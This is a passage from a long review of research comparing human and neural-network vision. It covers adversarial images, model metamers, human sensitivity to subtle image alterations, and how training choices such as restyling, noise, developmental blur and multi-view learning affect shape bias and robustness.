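Here δ is any change to the image within a small fixed limit, and the second formula uses the worst such change. A feature is useful if the first average is positive, meaning that it correlates with the label, and robust if the second average is positive too. Suppose snout shape has a usefulness of 0.6, which the worst change lowers to 0.5, so it still indicates the right animal. A faint fur pattern might have a usefulness of 0.4, which the worst change lowers to −0.5, so it then indicates the wrong one. Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two features, because both help classify unaltered photographs.

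To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on photographs whose labels look wrong to people. For example, they might alter a photograph of a dog slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". After treating the whole training set this way, they trained a new network on it and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. They chose the new labels at random in one version and by a fixed rule in another, such as changing every "dog" label to "cat". They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into nine classes.

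| Training images | CIFAR-10, % correct | Restricted ImageNet, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, random labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would score about 10 per cent. The fixed rule is the harder test because the visible animal always predicts the wrong label, so a network that learned only visible features would call real dogs cats and score close to zero. These networks must have learned a good deal from the tiny alterations, and what they learned also works on ordinary photographs. Networks trained on similar photographs probably learn similar fragile features, which would explain why adversarial images transfer between networks.

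Later work has narrowed the claim. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built one set of images with only robust features and another with only non-robust ones, then trained networks on each set by four methods, three of which do not use labels. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on the robust images kept at least 79 per cent of the accuracy obtained with ordinary photographs under every method. Networks trained on the non-robust images kept as little as 31 per cent with one method. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training. Ilyas and colleagues' result stands because they defined usefulness by labels, but the fragile features seem to carry less general information about images than the word "feature" suggests.

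Some adversarial images may not use features of the data at all. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) reproduced the experiment with wrong-looking labels, then compared each attacked network with four others that differed only in their random starting weights. They call an altered image an adversarial bug if it does not affect the other four, because it exploits a weakness particular to one network. Bugs made up a sizeable share of the successful images when the alterations were very small, while larger alterations mostly used non-robust features. The team also designed images to fool one network without transferring to others. When they flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured these images, about 86 per cent went back to their original label, whereas 95 per cent of ordinary adversarial images kept the wrong one. The findings are compatible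 with those of Ilyas and colleagues, who had allowed for such other causes.

### Different pictures, same activity

The term "metamer" comes from the study of perception, where it means two physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same colour. Networks have metamers because they discard information. In the pooling example from the first section, a block containing 540, 0, 120 and 60 became 540. A block containing 540, 300, 10 and 90 gives the same result, so no later layer can recover the difference.

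Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, used this to compare what networks and people ignore. They first recorded a network's activity at one stage for a natural photograph. A program then started from random noise and adjusted its pixels, leaving the network's weights alone, to reduce this quantity:

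difference = ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

A is the list of activities for the photograph, A′ is the list for the new image, and ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of squares. If A is (3, 4) and A′ is (3, 4.1), the difference is 0.1/5, or 2 per cent. In a feedforward network, a close match at one stage produces a close match at every later stage, including the final answer. Earlier stages can still differ, so matching a late stage allows much larger changes to the image than matching an early one.

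If people ignored the same things as the network, they would recognise every metamer as the object in the photograph. Twenty-two people sorted metamers from five standard networks into 16 categories, with a mask after each image. Another 21 people did the same for five networks with larger training sets, including transformers and two versions of CLIP. For all ten networks, recognition fell as the matched stage moved deeper, and by the last stages it was close to the chance level of 6 per cent. Many late metamers looked like plain noise, although the networks classified them as confidently as the photographs. (A poor match cannot explain this, because the team kept only metamers whose activity matched far better than that of random pairs of photographs.)

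People mostly failed to recognise late metamers even when the networks had been trained without labels or on the restyled photographs that raise shape bias. A network can evidently learn to rely more on shape than texture and still respond to a patch of noise as it does to a picture of a dog.

Adversarial training helped more. A program alters the training images to mislead the network, which must still learn the correct labels. People recognised the metamers of networks trained this way significantly better than those of ordinary networks, though less well than natural photographs. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. A constraint that favoured smooth images also made an ordinary AlexNet's metamers easier to recognise, but less so than adversarial training did, so excess fine detail does not fully explain why metamers are hard to recognise.

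Evidence suggests that robustness does not make metamers recognisable. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was only 0.31, which could be due to chance. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that resisted adversarial images equally well. One smooths its feature maps before shrinking them, and the other begins with filters modelled on the primary visual cortex. People recognised the first network's metamers much better. A network can be robust without having recognisable metamers because robustness only requires its response to stay the same when an image changes in ways people ignore. For its metamers to be recognisable, its response must also change when the image changes in ways that matter to people.

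Other networks also generally failed to recognise the late metamers of an ordinary ResNet-50. Much of what that network discards is therefore specific to it, and object recognition does not require discarding it. This does not mean that the network will fail on photographs, because the program searched among all possible images, most of which look like noise, and a camera would almost never produce such an image. Metamers are better evidence of how a network works than of how often it will make mistakes.

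### Brief exposure and wrong answers

Until 2018, claims about whether people respond to adversarial images rested mostly on assumption. Elsayed and colleagues tested the question with images that misled ten networks at once when first passed through a model of the retina's uneven resolution. Thirty-eight people saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. For images that belonged to one of the two classes, the changes to each pixel were as large as 32 of 256 brightness levels, enough for people to notice.

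People made more errors on these images than on images with the same change flipped upside down. The flipped change has almost the same statistics but no longer lines up with the picture, and it hardly affected networks. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in what appears to be the same experiment, the increase in errors was probably between 4 and 9 percentage points. By comparison, one ordinary network that was not used to make the adversarial images was misled by them between 57 and 87 per cent of the time.

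The extra errors may have occurred only because the changes hid important parts of the animal. In a later test with cats and dogs, people with unlimited time still misclassified 13.5 per cent of adversarial images and 8.9 per cent of control images, and Veerabadran and colleagues accept that obscured detail may explain part of the original effect. But it does not explain the results of another condition that Elsayed and colleagues tested. They showed, for example, an aeroplane altered towards "dog", by up to 40 levels this time, and offered only "cat" and "dog" as answers. People chose the class favoured by the alteration more often than chance would predict, even though the original image contained no dog features to hide.

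### Guessing what the machine would answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, gave people unlimited time and a different task. In most of their experiments, people guessed which label a machine had given an image. Many of the images were "fooling" images, abstract patterns or coloured static that a network confidently labels as an object. In the first experiment, people chose between the network's label and a random one for 48 patterns and picked the network's label 74 per cent of the time. Results were similar for several other kinds of image, including handwritten digits with altered pixels and photographs with a small patch of noise in the corner.

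Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the percentage of people who agreed with the machine more often than chance, which was high throughout. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and calculated how often people agreed with the machine on average. The table shows both measures.

| Task | People above chance (%) | Average agreement (%) | Chance (%) |
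|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern: network's label or a random one | 98 | 74.2 | 50 |
| Pattern: network's first or second choice | 91 | 61.6 | 50 |
| Pattern: 48 labels | 88 | 10.1 | 2.1 |
| Static: match a label to one of 8 images | 81 | 29.0 | 12.5 |
| Altered digits | 89 | 16.0 | 11.1 |
| Photograph with a patch of noise | 87 | 73.5 | 50 |
| 3D object with altered surface | 83 | 59.6 | 50 |

The largest discrepancy is in the task with 48 labels. Participants counted as agreeing with the network if they matched it on 2 of the 48 images, as did half of those who matched it once. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45 per cent of participants guessing at random would count as agreeing under that rule. None of the 335 people in the two versions of this task matched the network on half of the images or more. Average agreement was still about five times the chance level, so people were getting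 some information from the patterns.

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were eliminating labels by colour or simple form. One pattern contained a glowing orange curve, which the network labelled "volcano". That label is easy to guess when the alternatives are random, so the team offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can also look like a glowing curve. Across ten such patterns, people agreed with the network 28.5 per cent of the time when given competing labels and 49.8 per cent when given random ones, where chance was 25 per cent. When the team used the least convincing image for each label, agreement fell below chance, although the network was just as confident. On static that the team generated, people agreed with networks no more often than chance would predict.

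The 28.5 per cent figure is not neutral either, because the researchers picked alternative labels that they judged to be confusing, which may have made the task too hard, just as random labels make it too easy. The comparison does show that the patterns help people narrow the options but not identify an object, whereas the network chose one label out of 1,000 with over 99 per cent confidence.

Zhou and Firestone had themselves suggested a similar interpretation. A cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog, and a standard classifier cannot express the difference. They also doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the altered panda, and argued that such failures may reflect the limits of the human eye more than how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that many adversarial changes, such as a new colour or pose, are plainly visible to people but alter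 only the network's response.

### What a bias of two percentage points can support

Veerabadran and colleagues, from Google and Google DeepMind, returned to subtle changes in natural photographs. People saw two altered versions of the same picture, side by side, for as long as they liked. For example, one version of a vase of flowers might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and the researchers would ask which looked more like a cat. Both versions show the same vase, so people could not base their choice on the main subject. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

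Even when no pixel value changed by more than 2 levels out of 255, people chose the version that the networks favoured on 52 per cent of trials, slightly more often than chance. A network that had not been used to make the images chose it on 85.3 per cent. Across three experiments with nearly 400 people each, people's bias with changes this small was between 0.18 and 0.20 standard deviations. The bias grew with the size of the change, up to the maximum of 16 levels.

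People would score 52 per cent if the alteration determined their answers on 4 per cent of trials and they guessed on the rest (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.5 = 0.52). The equivalent figure for the network is about 71 per cent of trials. A weak influence on every trial would give the same average. If people's scores follow a bell curve, a bias of 0.18 standard deviations puts about 57 per cent of people above chance. The effect is reliable across a large group but barely helps predict one person's answer.

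Even a bias this small shows that these changes affect human vision, if nothing simpler explains it. In the strongest control, people saw the same pair but had to choose the more truck-like picture. Their choices shifted accordingly, so they were not just picking the sharper or less damaged one. The bias cannot show that anyone saw a cat in the vase, and people made relatively few errors when they classified single altered pictures, even at 16 levels. The difference between 52 and 85 per cent also suggests that people and networks do not give these features similar weight.

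The shared signal may consist partly of faint edges. At 16 levels, when people were asked which image looked more like the target, they strongly preferred images altered with a transformer to ones altered with a convolutional network, by 0.91 standard deviations. The transformer's alterations followed the contours in the picture more closely. People's preferences also correlated weakly (0.16) with the difference in edge strength.

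### Steering people with robustly trained networks

Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise, and it also changes which alterations affect people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 to alter photographs. (ANN stands for artificial neural network.) The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each image for 200 milliseconds without a mask and chose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab.

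The team limited the total change, ‖δ‖, to 30 on a scale where two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. At that limit, alterations designed with the ordinary network hardly affected people. When the alterations were designed with a robustly trained network, about 90 per cent of people's answers no longer matched the original photograph. When the team aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by chance. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target, within the same limit, had no such effect. Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the results do not depend on brief viewing.

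These alterations are much larger than the ones in the Google DeepMind study. Spread evenly over the image, a total change of 30 is about 20 brightness levels per pixel value (30/√150,528 × 255), though the program can concentrate the change where it has the most effect. People also needed about twice as much change as the robust networks did for the same disruption. The two studies are therefore more consistent than they appear from their headline figures. The fragile features that dominate an ordinary network have a barely measurable influence on people, but people also use the features that survive adversarial training.

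Gaziv and colleagues describe their results as unexpected weak points in human vision, but it is debatable whether people who answer "bird" are wrong, since a picture of a dog altered to have a beak and feathers partly shows a bird. Elsayed and colleagues had raised the same problem when they asked whether a picture of a cat that looked like a dog even on long viewing was objectively one or the other. Different people may also see different things in such borderline pictures. That is the hypothesis behind the images in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025), which were generated where a network's output is split between two classes.

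## What training and design do to the gap

CLIP matches people better than an ordinary ResNet-50 on many tests, but the two also differ in their training images, the number of those images, and their training task, any of which could explain the result. The best way to separate these causes is to change one and hold the others fixed, as Gaziv and colleagues did when they compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. Researchers have tried this with the training images, their order, the task and, less often, the network's design.

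### Restyled, noisy and blurred training images

Geirhos and colleagues made the restyled photographs that raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22 to 81 per cent by giving each ImageNet photograph the style of a painting chosen at random from 79,434. A restyled lemur keeps its outline, but unrelated brushstrokes replace its fur. The team made the test pictures with a different style-transfer program, so the network could not score well just by learning one program's quirks.

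BagNets classify pictures from small patches, so their accuracy on restyled pictures indicates how much local information the restyling removed. A BagNet with patches 9 pixels wide, trained on restyled pictures, had the right label among its first five guesses for only 10 per cent of new restyled pictures, compared with 70 per cent for ordinary photographs. With 33-pixel patches, the figure for restyled pictures was 48.9 per cent. Restyling evidently destroys fine texture but spares larger fragments, so a network can do fairly well without relating distant parts of an object. This may be why training on restyled pictures hardly changed the configural score.

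Training on restyled images also made ResNet-50 more accurate on almost every distortion tested, including noise, low contrast and eidolons, none of which it had trained on. It did worse only on blur. Geirhos and colleagues suspect this is because the restyled images contain too much fine detail and too many sharp edges. On ordinary photographs, the network's first guess was right 60.2 per cent of the time, compared with 76.1 per cent for the standard version. Training on both kinds of image and then again on ordinary ones raised this to 76.7 per cent.

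Noise training allows a more direct comparison with people. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision*, first compared people with standard networks in white noise, which changes each pixel independently, and in phase-scrambled noise, whose cloudy blotches have the same mix of spatial frequencies as natural images. They measured how much of the picture an observer needed for 50 per cent accuracy, on a scale from 0 (only noise) to 1 (only the picture). Twenty people needed 0.255 in white noise and 0.315 in phase-scrambled noise. Eight standard networks needed 0.535 and 0.446, so they were worse than people in both and had more trouble with white noise, which people found easier. A test with only one kind of noise could easily miss this difference.

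White noise should be the easier of the two kinds, because averaging neighbouring pixels cancels much of it, but the standard networks had not learned to do this. Jang and colleagues trained VGG-19 further on 16 categories of object with both kinds of noise. Training at a single noise level greatly reduced its accuracy on clean pictures, but including clean pictures in the training prevented this. The network then outperformed all 20 people on both kinds of noise and, like them, did better on white noise.

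A network can outperform people without resembling them, so the team also compared results on individual pictures. In another experiment, 20 people watched 800 pictures emerge slowly from white noise and stopped each one when they recognised the object. The noise-trained network's thresholds had a correlation of 0.53 with people's, compared with 0.24 for a VGG-19 given the same amount of extra training on clean pictures. The correlation between two halves of the human group was 0.94, so a large difference remained between the noise-trained network and people.

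Jang and colleagues then scanned the brains of eight people as they viewed 16 pictures of objects, each shown clean and in both kinds of noise. They calculated how similar the brain activity was for every pair of the 48 images, and did the same for each layer of the network. From the fourth layer onwards, the noise-trained network's similarities matched the brain's better than the standard network's did, in both early and late visual areas. But two thirds of the images were noisy, and a network whose responses change little when noise is added will tend to match a brain that is also robust to noise, even if the two achieve this in different ways.

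The noise-trained networks also did better than standard ones on salt-and-pepper noise and on photographs of vehicles in rain, snow or fog. Transfer between kinds of noise was weaker in the 2018 experiments. One possible reason is that Jang and colleagues used Gaussian noise, which occasionally changes a pixel by a very large amount and so resembles salt-and-pepper noise more than uniform noise does. They also started from a network already trained on clean photographs.

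*Better Models Through Worse Images* (Parde, Zhao and Tong, 2026) compared several such treatments on AlexNet and VGG-19. Training on blurred pictures helped most broadly, with gains on both blur and noise. Noise training helped greatly with noise and a little with blur, while simulated snow, fog and rain helped least. The weather effects may have been too mild, since networks trained on weaker noise did about as poorly as the weather-trained ones. Training on any of the degraded images brought the networks' thresholds closer to people's, and noise training brought them closest.

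### How much a child has seen

The 2021 retest suggested that a network can also become robust by training on hundreds of millions of images. If people acquire robustness in the same way, young children should be much less robust than adults. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested this with 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. They turned the standard test into a game for the children. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds before a mask, and the children pointed to one of 16 icons to answer.

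Even the 4- to 6-year-olds did better than VGG-19 and ResNeXt, two networks trained on ImageNet, on pictures with salt-and-pepper noise or eidolon distortions. The children were less accurate than adults overall, but mostly because they had trouble with particular categories. They recognised only 36 per cent of undistorted clocks, for example, compared with 97 per cent for adults. Relative to their scores on undistorted pictures, they lost about as much accuracy as adults when the noise increased, and only slightly more with eidolons.

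Huber and colleagues estimated how many images children have seen by multiplying the children's waking time by their rate of fixations, the moments when the eyes settle on a point. By age five, a child awake 12 hours a day has had about 79 million waking seconds. At 2.56 fixations per second, that makes about 200 million images. This is an upper limit, because successive fixations often show nearly the same scene. Counting one new image every eight seconds gives about 10 million, and one per minute gives 1.3 million, the size of ImageNet.

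A network usually processes each training photograph many times. When Huber and colleagues counted every repetition, the two ImageNet networks had processed about as many images as the youngest group of children had seen, by the higher estimates, yet the networks were 15 to 30 per cent less robust. The network SWAG was about as robust as the 13- to 15-year-olds, but it had processed 7.2 billion images, while they had seen at most 779 million. The comparison is less clear when each photograph is counted only once, because BiT-M, trained on 14 million photographs, was then roughly as efficient in its use of images as a child of six or seven, by one of the estimates.

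Huber and colleagues used only pictures that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments, which favoured people somewhat. Each experiment also had only three adults. Neither problem could easily explain a tenfold difference in data. But an "image" means something different for a child than for a network. A child sees a cup from many angles while reaching for it, and may replay the experience in sleep. A child also starts with a brain shaped by evolution. The results show that people do not need billions of separate images, but they do not show which of these advantages makes up the difference.

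Huber's results are also compatible with learning before the age of four. Jang and colleagues suggest that people acquire robustness partly through experience, citing a study in which children improved considerably at recognising objects in noise between the ages of three and five. That improvement fits Huber's results if most of the learning happens early. Shape seems to matter even sooner, since Indiana University's *Learning from infant perspective* reports that toddlers identified silhouettes about as well as realistic pictures, and both better than blurred ones.

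### Starting with poor vision

Newborns see blurred, low-contrast images with little colour, whereas a network usually trains on sharp colour photographs from the start. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitated the development of human vision during training. They collected measurements of vision from birth to 25 years, assigned a simulated age to each pass through the training photographs, and altered the photographs to match vision at that age.

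The first alteration is blur, which is set according to visual acuity. A viewer with 20/600 acuity must stand 20 feet away to see what an adult with normal vision sees from 600 feet. For an image 224 pixels wide, Lu and colleagues represent this acuity with a blur of about 9 pixels, compared with 0.3 pixels for normal adult acuity.

The second removes patterns that a young viewer could not detect because their contrast is too low. A program breaks the photograph down into wave patterns of different spatial frequencies and measures the power of each, meaning how strongly it is present. It deletes every pattern whose power is below a threshold:

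threshold = P × β × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

P is the power of the strongest pattern in the photograph, C is contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1, and t is the age in months. The constant β sets how severe the loss is at birth, and λ sets how quickly it fades. Suppose P is 1,000,000, β is 0.0001 and λ is 100. If C is 0 at birth, the program deletes every pattern with a power below 100. If C has reached 0.9 by 200 months, the threshold is 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.1 / 2, or 5, and the program keeps most of the weaker patterns.

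The third alteration mixes the colour photograph with a grey copy. If colour sensitivity is 25 per cent, a pixel with a red value of 200 and a grey value of 80 gets a new red value of 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 80 = 110. All three alterations fade as the simulated age rises. The tests always use the original sharp images.

Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on 1.5 million photographs in several versions of this scheme. Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 34 per cent and an accuracy of 63.0 per cent. A version they tuned for accuracy had a shape bias of 70 per cent and an accuracy of 65.0 per cent. The version with the longest period of immature vision had a shape bias of 90 per cent, within the human range, but tuning for shape generally lowered accuracy somewhat. The shape bias appeared by a simulated age of about 20 months and then stayed fairly stable.

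They also trained networks with only some of the alterations, to find out which one mattered.

| Which aspects of vision matured during training | Shape bias (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 34 |
| Acuity | 41 |
| Acuity and colour | 44 |
| Contrast sensitivity | 73 |
| All three | 85 |

Most of the effect came from contrast, although earlier research focused on blur. Lu and colleagues explain that strong patterns mainly carry an object's overall form, while weak ones carry texture. The contrast step may therefore work much as restyling does, by removing the texture that a network would otherwise learn to use.

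However, this training seems to have improved recognition of global shape more than restyling did. On pictures in which a scene, such as a market or forest, forms the shape of an object, a network trained with the strongest version named the hidden shape 36.2 per cent of the time. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 8.7 per cent and one trained on restyled photographs 14.3. GPT-4o scored 15.2 per cent and Gemini 2.0 Flash 21.2, but these two figures are weak evidence that the models can't recognise the shapes. The instruction that Lu and colleagues print is to give one of 1,000 labels and does not mention a hidden shape, so a model that named the scene was following it.

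On severely distorted images, the network trained with the balanced version of the scheme was also about twice as accurate as the ordinary network for noise, blur and weather effects, and three to four times as accurate for faults such as pixelation. The improvement on noise is more interesting than the one on blur, because the training included blurred pictures but no added noise.

To test whether order mattered, Lu and colleagues trained a network with the same levels of acuity, contrast and colour in a random sequence. It made fewer decisions by shape than the network trained with the natural sequence, so order has an effect. But only the natural sequence ends with a long run of nearly normal photographs, which resemble the test images. The advantage could come from starting with poor vision, finishing with good vision, or both. A sequence that is shuffled at first but ends with the same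 clear photographs would help to separate these explanations.

In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained networks, without labels, on videos of objects, with colour and sharpness improving over time and neighbouring frames changing smoothly. Each of these three features, and their combination, made the networks more robust to degraded images.

### Training a network to look where people look

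Researchers can change what the network has to learn from the pictures instead of changing the pictures themselves. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) began with an online game called ClickMe. A player uncovers the parts of a photograph that seem most useful for recognising the object, and a partner tries to name it from those parts alone. Averaging the clicks across players gives a map of the regions people consider important. The game produced maps for 196,499 ImageNet photographs.

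The team made a comparable map for each network by calculating how much a tiny change at each pixel would alter the network's score. The best of the 84 networks matched people only 38 per cent as well as two groups of people matched each other. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network, reached 22 per cent, no better than a BagNet. The average of all human maps, which mostly marks the centre of the picture, matched an individual human map better than about half of the networks did.

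Fel and colleagues then added a training penalty for relying on different regions of an image than people do. The program compares a map of each region's importance to people with a map of its importance to the network. It rescales both maps to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then sets negative values to 0 so that only the important regions count. Suppose a photograph has four regions, with a dog's face in the first and grass in the third. People might give these the values 8, 2, 1 and 1, which become 1.7, 0, 0 and 0. A network that relies on the grass might have 1, 1, 8 and 2, which become 0, 0, 1.7 and 0. The penalty is the square root of 1.7² + 1.7², or about 2.4, and it would be 0 if the maps agreed. The program repeats this at several levels of coarseness and adds the result to the usual penalty for wrong labels.

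With this training, a vision transformer's match with people rose from 28.7 to 72.6 per cent on photographs outside the training set, and its accuracy rose by 4 per cent. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 also improved on both measures. The training directly rewards a higher match on the maps, so a second test is more informative. People and networks had to decide whether a picture contained an animal from only some of its important pixels, and people had 550 milliseconds to answer. As more pixels appeared, the retrained transformer's accuracy rose much as people's did, although its training had not required this.

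It is less certain that the maps helped because they came from people. The maps show where the object is, which ordinary labels do not, so object outlines drawn by a program might also have helped. The players' partner in ClickMe was a network, VGG-16, so people may have learned to click on regions that suited it. Fel and colleagues did not test blur, noise or changes of geometry.

### Learning from several views

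A more natural task is to infer a scene's layout from pictures taken at different points in it. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) tested VGGT, a transformer trained this way. Given several views of a scene, it learns to predict where each camera stood, how far away each pixel is, and how uncertain each distance estimate is. People get related information from having two eyes and moving around.

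In the test, two pictures show one object from different angles and a third shows another object, and the observer has to pick the odd one out. The objects ranged from chairs to abstract shapes without names. VGGT was not trained on this task, so the team used its confidence to determine its choice. Only views of the same object should fit together into a consistent layout, so the team took the odd one out to be the picture that gave the lowest confidence when paired with the others.

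VGGT scored 83.0 and people scored 78.9 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. DINOv2, the network that supplies VGGT's first stage, scored 28.5. VGGT was less confident on the trials that people found difficult. Human accuracy was 63.0 per cent on the trials where VGGT's confidence was lowest and 92.5 per cent where it was highest. Trials that took people longer also tended to need more of VGGT's layers before the right answer became stable.

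The large difference between VGGT and DINOv2 has causes besides the training task. VGGT has many additional layers, processes two pictures together and learned from measured distances. DINOv2 processed each picture separately, and the team then compared its responses. A fairer test would train the extra layers on the same pictures with a different task. The pictures were also undistorted, so the result is more relevant to unusual viewpoints than to blur or noise. Still, it adds to the evidence from *Computational origins of shape perception* that connected views help networks learn about shape.

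### Convolution, attention and recurrence

Comparisons of designs are fair only if the networks were trained the same way, and few so far meet this condition. Lu and colleagues come closest, having applied their scheme with the same settings to seven convolutional networks and two transformers. Shape bias rose substantially in all nine. Fel and colleagues trained three convolutional networks and a transformer by one recipe, and all four became more like people. The transformer gained most, which surprised the team because convolution's built-in focus on neighbouring pixels had made it the usual choice for modelling human vision.

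Networks with the same design can also perform differently because of their training, as SigLIP and the ordinary transformer did in the anagram test. In tests where researchers have varied both training and design, training seems to matter more than the choice between convolution and attention.

The effect of recurrence is harder to assess. The earlier comparison of CORnet-S with ResNet-50 is inconclusive because the two networks differ in more than their connections. A convincing test would compare a recurrent network with a feedforward one that has the same training and performs as many steps of computation, and would include the images that take the brain longer to process.

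### More accurate networks as models of the brain

For years, networks that recognised objects better also predicted brain activity better, so researchers could hope that engineering would produce good models of vision as a by-product. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) argue in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that this trend has ended. They use three measures of similarity to biological vision, none of which counts errors on distorted images.

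The first measure is how well a weighted sum of a network's responses predicts the activity of neurons in the monkey inferior temporal cortex (IT). The match improved until networks reached about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, then declined. At the peak, the best networks explained about half of the variation. The second measure uses recordings made while monkeys looked at different points in natural photographs, and shows a similar reversal. EVA-02, a 2023 network that is more accurate than people on ImageNet, matched IT no better than a small network from 2019. The third measure is agreement with the ClickMe maps. It peaked with an adversarially trained ResNet and fell sharply among more accurate networks, some of which relied on backgrounds or on writing in the picture.

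The best reply comes from behavioural evidence. Linsley and colleagues cite work in which networks' errors became more human-like as accuracy improved, including the 2021 retest, where the trend held for the pictures on which people were still ahead. VGGT's confidence also tracked how difficult the task was for people. A network can therefore become a better model of what people get right and wrong even as it models activity in IT less well.

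The behavioural evidence has limits too. The retest found no such trend where machines were more accurate than people. In Huber's noise experiment, which included some of the most robust networks of the time, error consistency on noisy pictures averaged 0.127 between networks and people, and 0.361 between people of different ages. Unequal accuracies may explain part of this difference. Even so, both kinds of evidence suggest that accuracy beyond the human level does not predict how closely machines resemble people.

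The ClickMe measure may also exaggerate the decline. A network's map records how strongly its score reacts to tiny changes in each pixel. Adversarial training directly changes that reaction, so it is not surprising that a network trained this way scored highest. Two networks could use the same part of a dog and still have different maps if one responds more erratically to single pixels. This objection does not apply to the two IT measures, which do not depend on these maps.

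Despite the decline, networks can become more accurate and more like people at the same time, as they did when Fel's experiment changed their training. Linsley and colleagues report that the same training also improved the match with IT. When they compared existing networks, none of the features they recorded, such as size, design or training data, explained how well the more accurate ones matched IT. They recommend more natural training data over ever larger collections from the internet.

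### Which causes the experiments separate

The evidence is strongest for training images as a cause of the gap, because Geirhos, Jang, Lu and their colleagues each changed the images and kept the network's design. Texture bias and weakness in noise cannot be fixed properties of convolution if the same convolutional network loses much of both after different training. But the experiments don't show that people became robust in the same way, since even children cope with unfamiliar distortions such as eidolons.

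It is unclear how much the number of training images matters by itself, because larger collections also contain more varied objects, more viewpoints and more bad photographs, and many come with text. Huber's results make it unlikely that people rely on quantity alone, but don't show what a network gains from another hundred million images. Researchers could test this by keeping the number of images fixed and varying only the share that are blurred, noisy or taken from odd angles.

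Different treatments also affect different parts of the gap. Restyling raised shape bias but made blurred images harder to recognise, and nobody has yet shown that multi-view training helps with two-tone images. To compare these causes, researchers would have to apply the treatments to one network, separately and together, and run every test on each version. Lu and colleagues used a small version of this design when they trained networks with seven combinations of acuity, contrast and colour.

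## Whether more human-like features make machine vision more robust

Training ResNet-50 on restyled photographs made it rely more on shape and cope better with noise, but the greater reliance on shape may not have caused the improvement. Restyling changes the training images, which could increase shape bias and robustness separately. More generally, there is good evidence that networks use different visual features from people and that many networks, especially older ones, are less robust than people, but this doesn't establish that the difference in features causes the weakness.

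If relying on shape makes vision models more robust, any method that raises shape bias should help them handle noise and blur. Otherwise, engineers would do better to work on noise and blur directly.

### Raising shape bias by another route

In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) looked for a way to raise shape bias without restyling. They turned photographs from 20 ImageNet classes into black and white edge drawings, which keep an object's contours and discard its texture. They trained versions of a small network, ResNet-18, on these drawings and on several mixtures, then trained each further with ordinary photographs included. All the versions scored about 87 per cent on clean photographs. For each version, the table shows how many of 100 pictures with conflicting shape and texture it labelled by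 shape and how many by texture, along with its average accuracy under 15 simulated distortions, including noise, blur and frost.

| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Distorted photographs, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs only | 11 | 39 | 64.7 |
| Restyled photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6 |
| Edge drawings | 46 | 15 | 62.0 |
| Restyled edge drawings | 55 | 6 | 71.8 |
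| Edge drawings, then restyled photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6 |
| Restyled edge drawings blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0 |

The network trained on edge drawings gave four times as many shape answers as the ordinary one but did slightly worse on distorted photographs. The network trained on blended pictures was the most robust, although it gave fewer shape answers than any other network trained on altered images. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that restyling helps because it varies the appearance of the training images widely while keeping them close to natural photographs, which would make the rise in shape bias a by-product.

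The ranking of the networks by shape bias is less secure than this conclusion, because it is based only on the number of shape answers. By the usual shape-bias formula, the network trained on restyled photographs scores 94 per cent (34/36) and the one trained on edge drawings 75 per cent (46/61), which reverses their order. The network trained on edge drawings still scores far above the ordinary network's 22 per cent but is no more robust, so a high shape bias is not enough to make a network robust. Some other way of using shape might still help, since a network trained on clean edge drawings may be easily misled by the false edges that noise creates.

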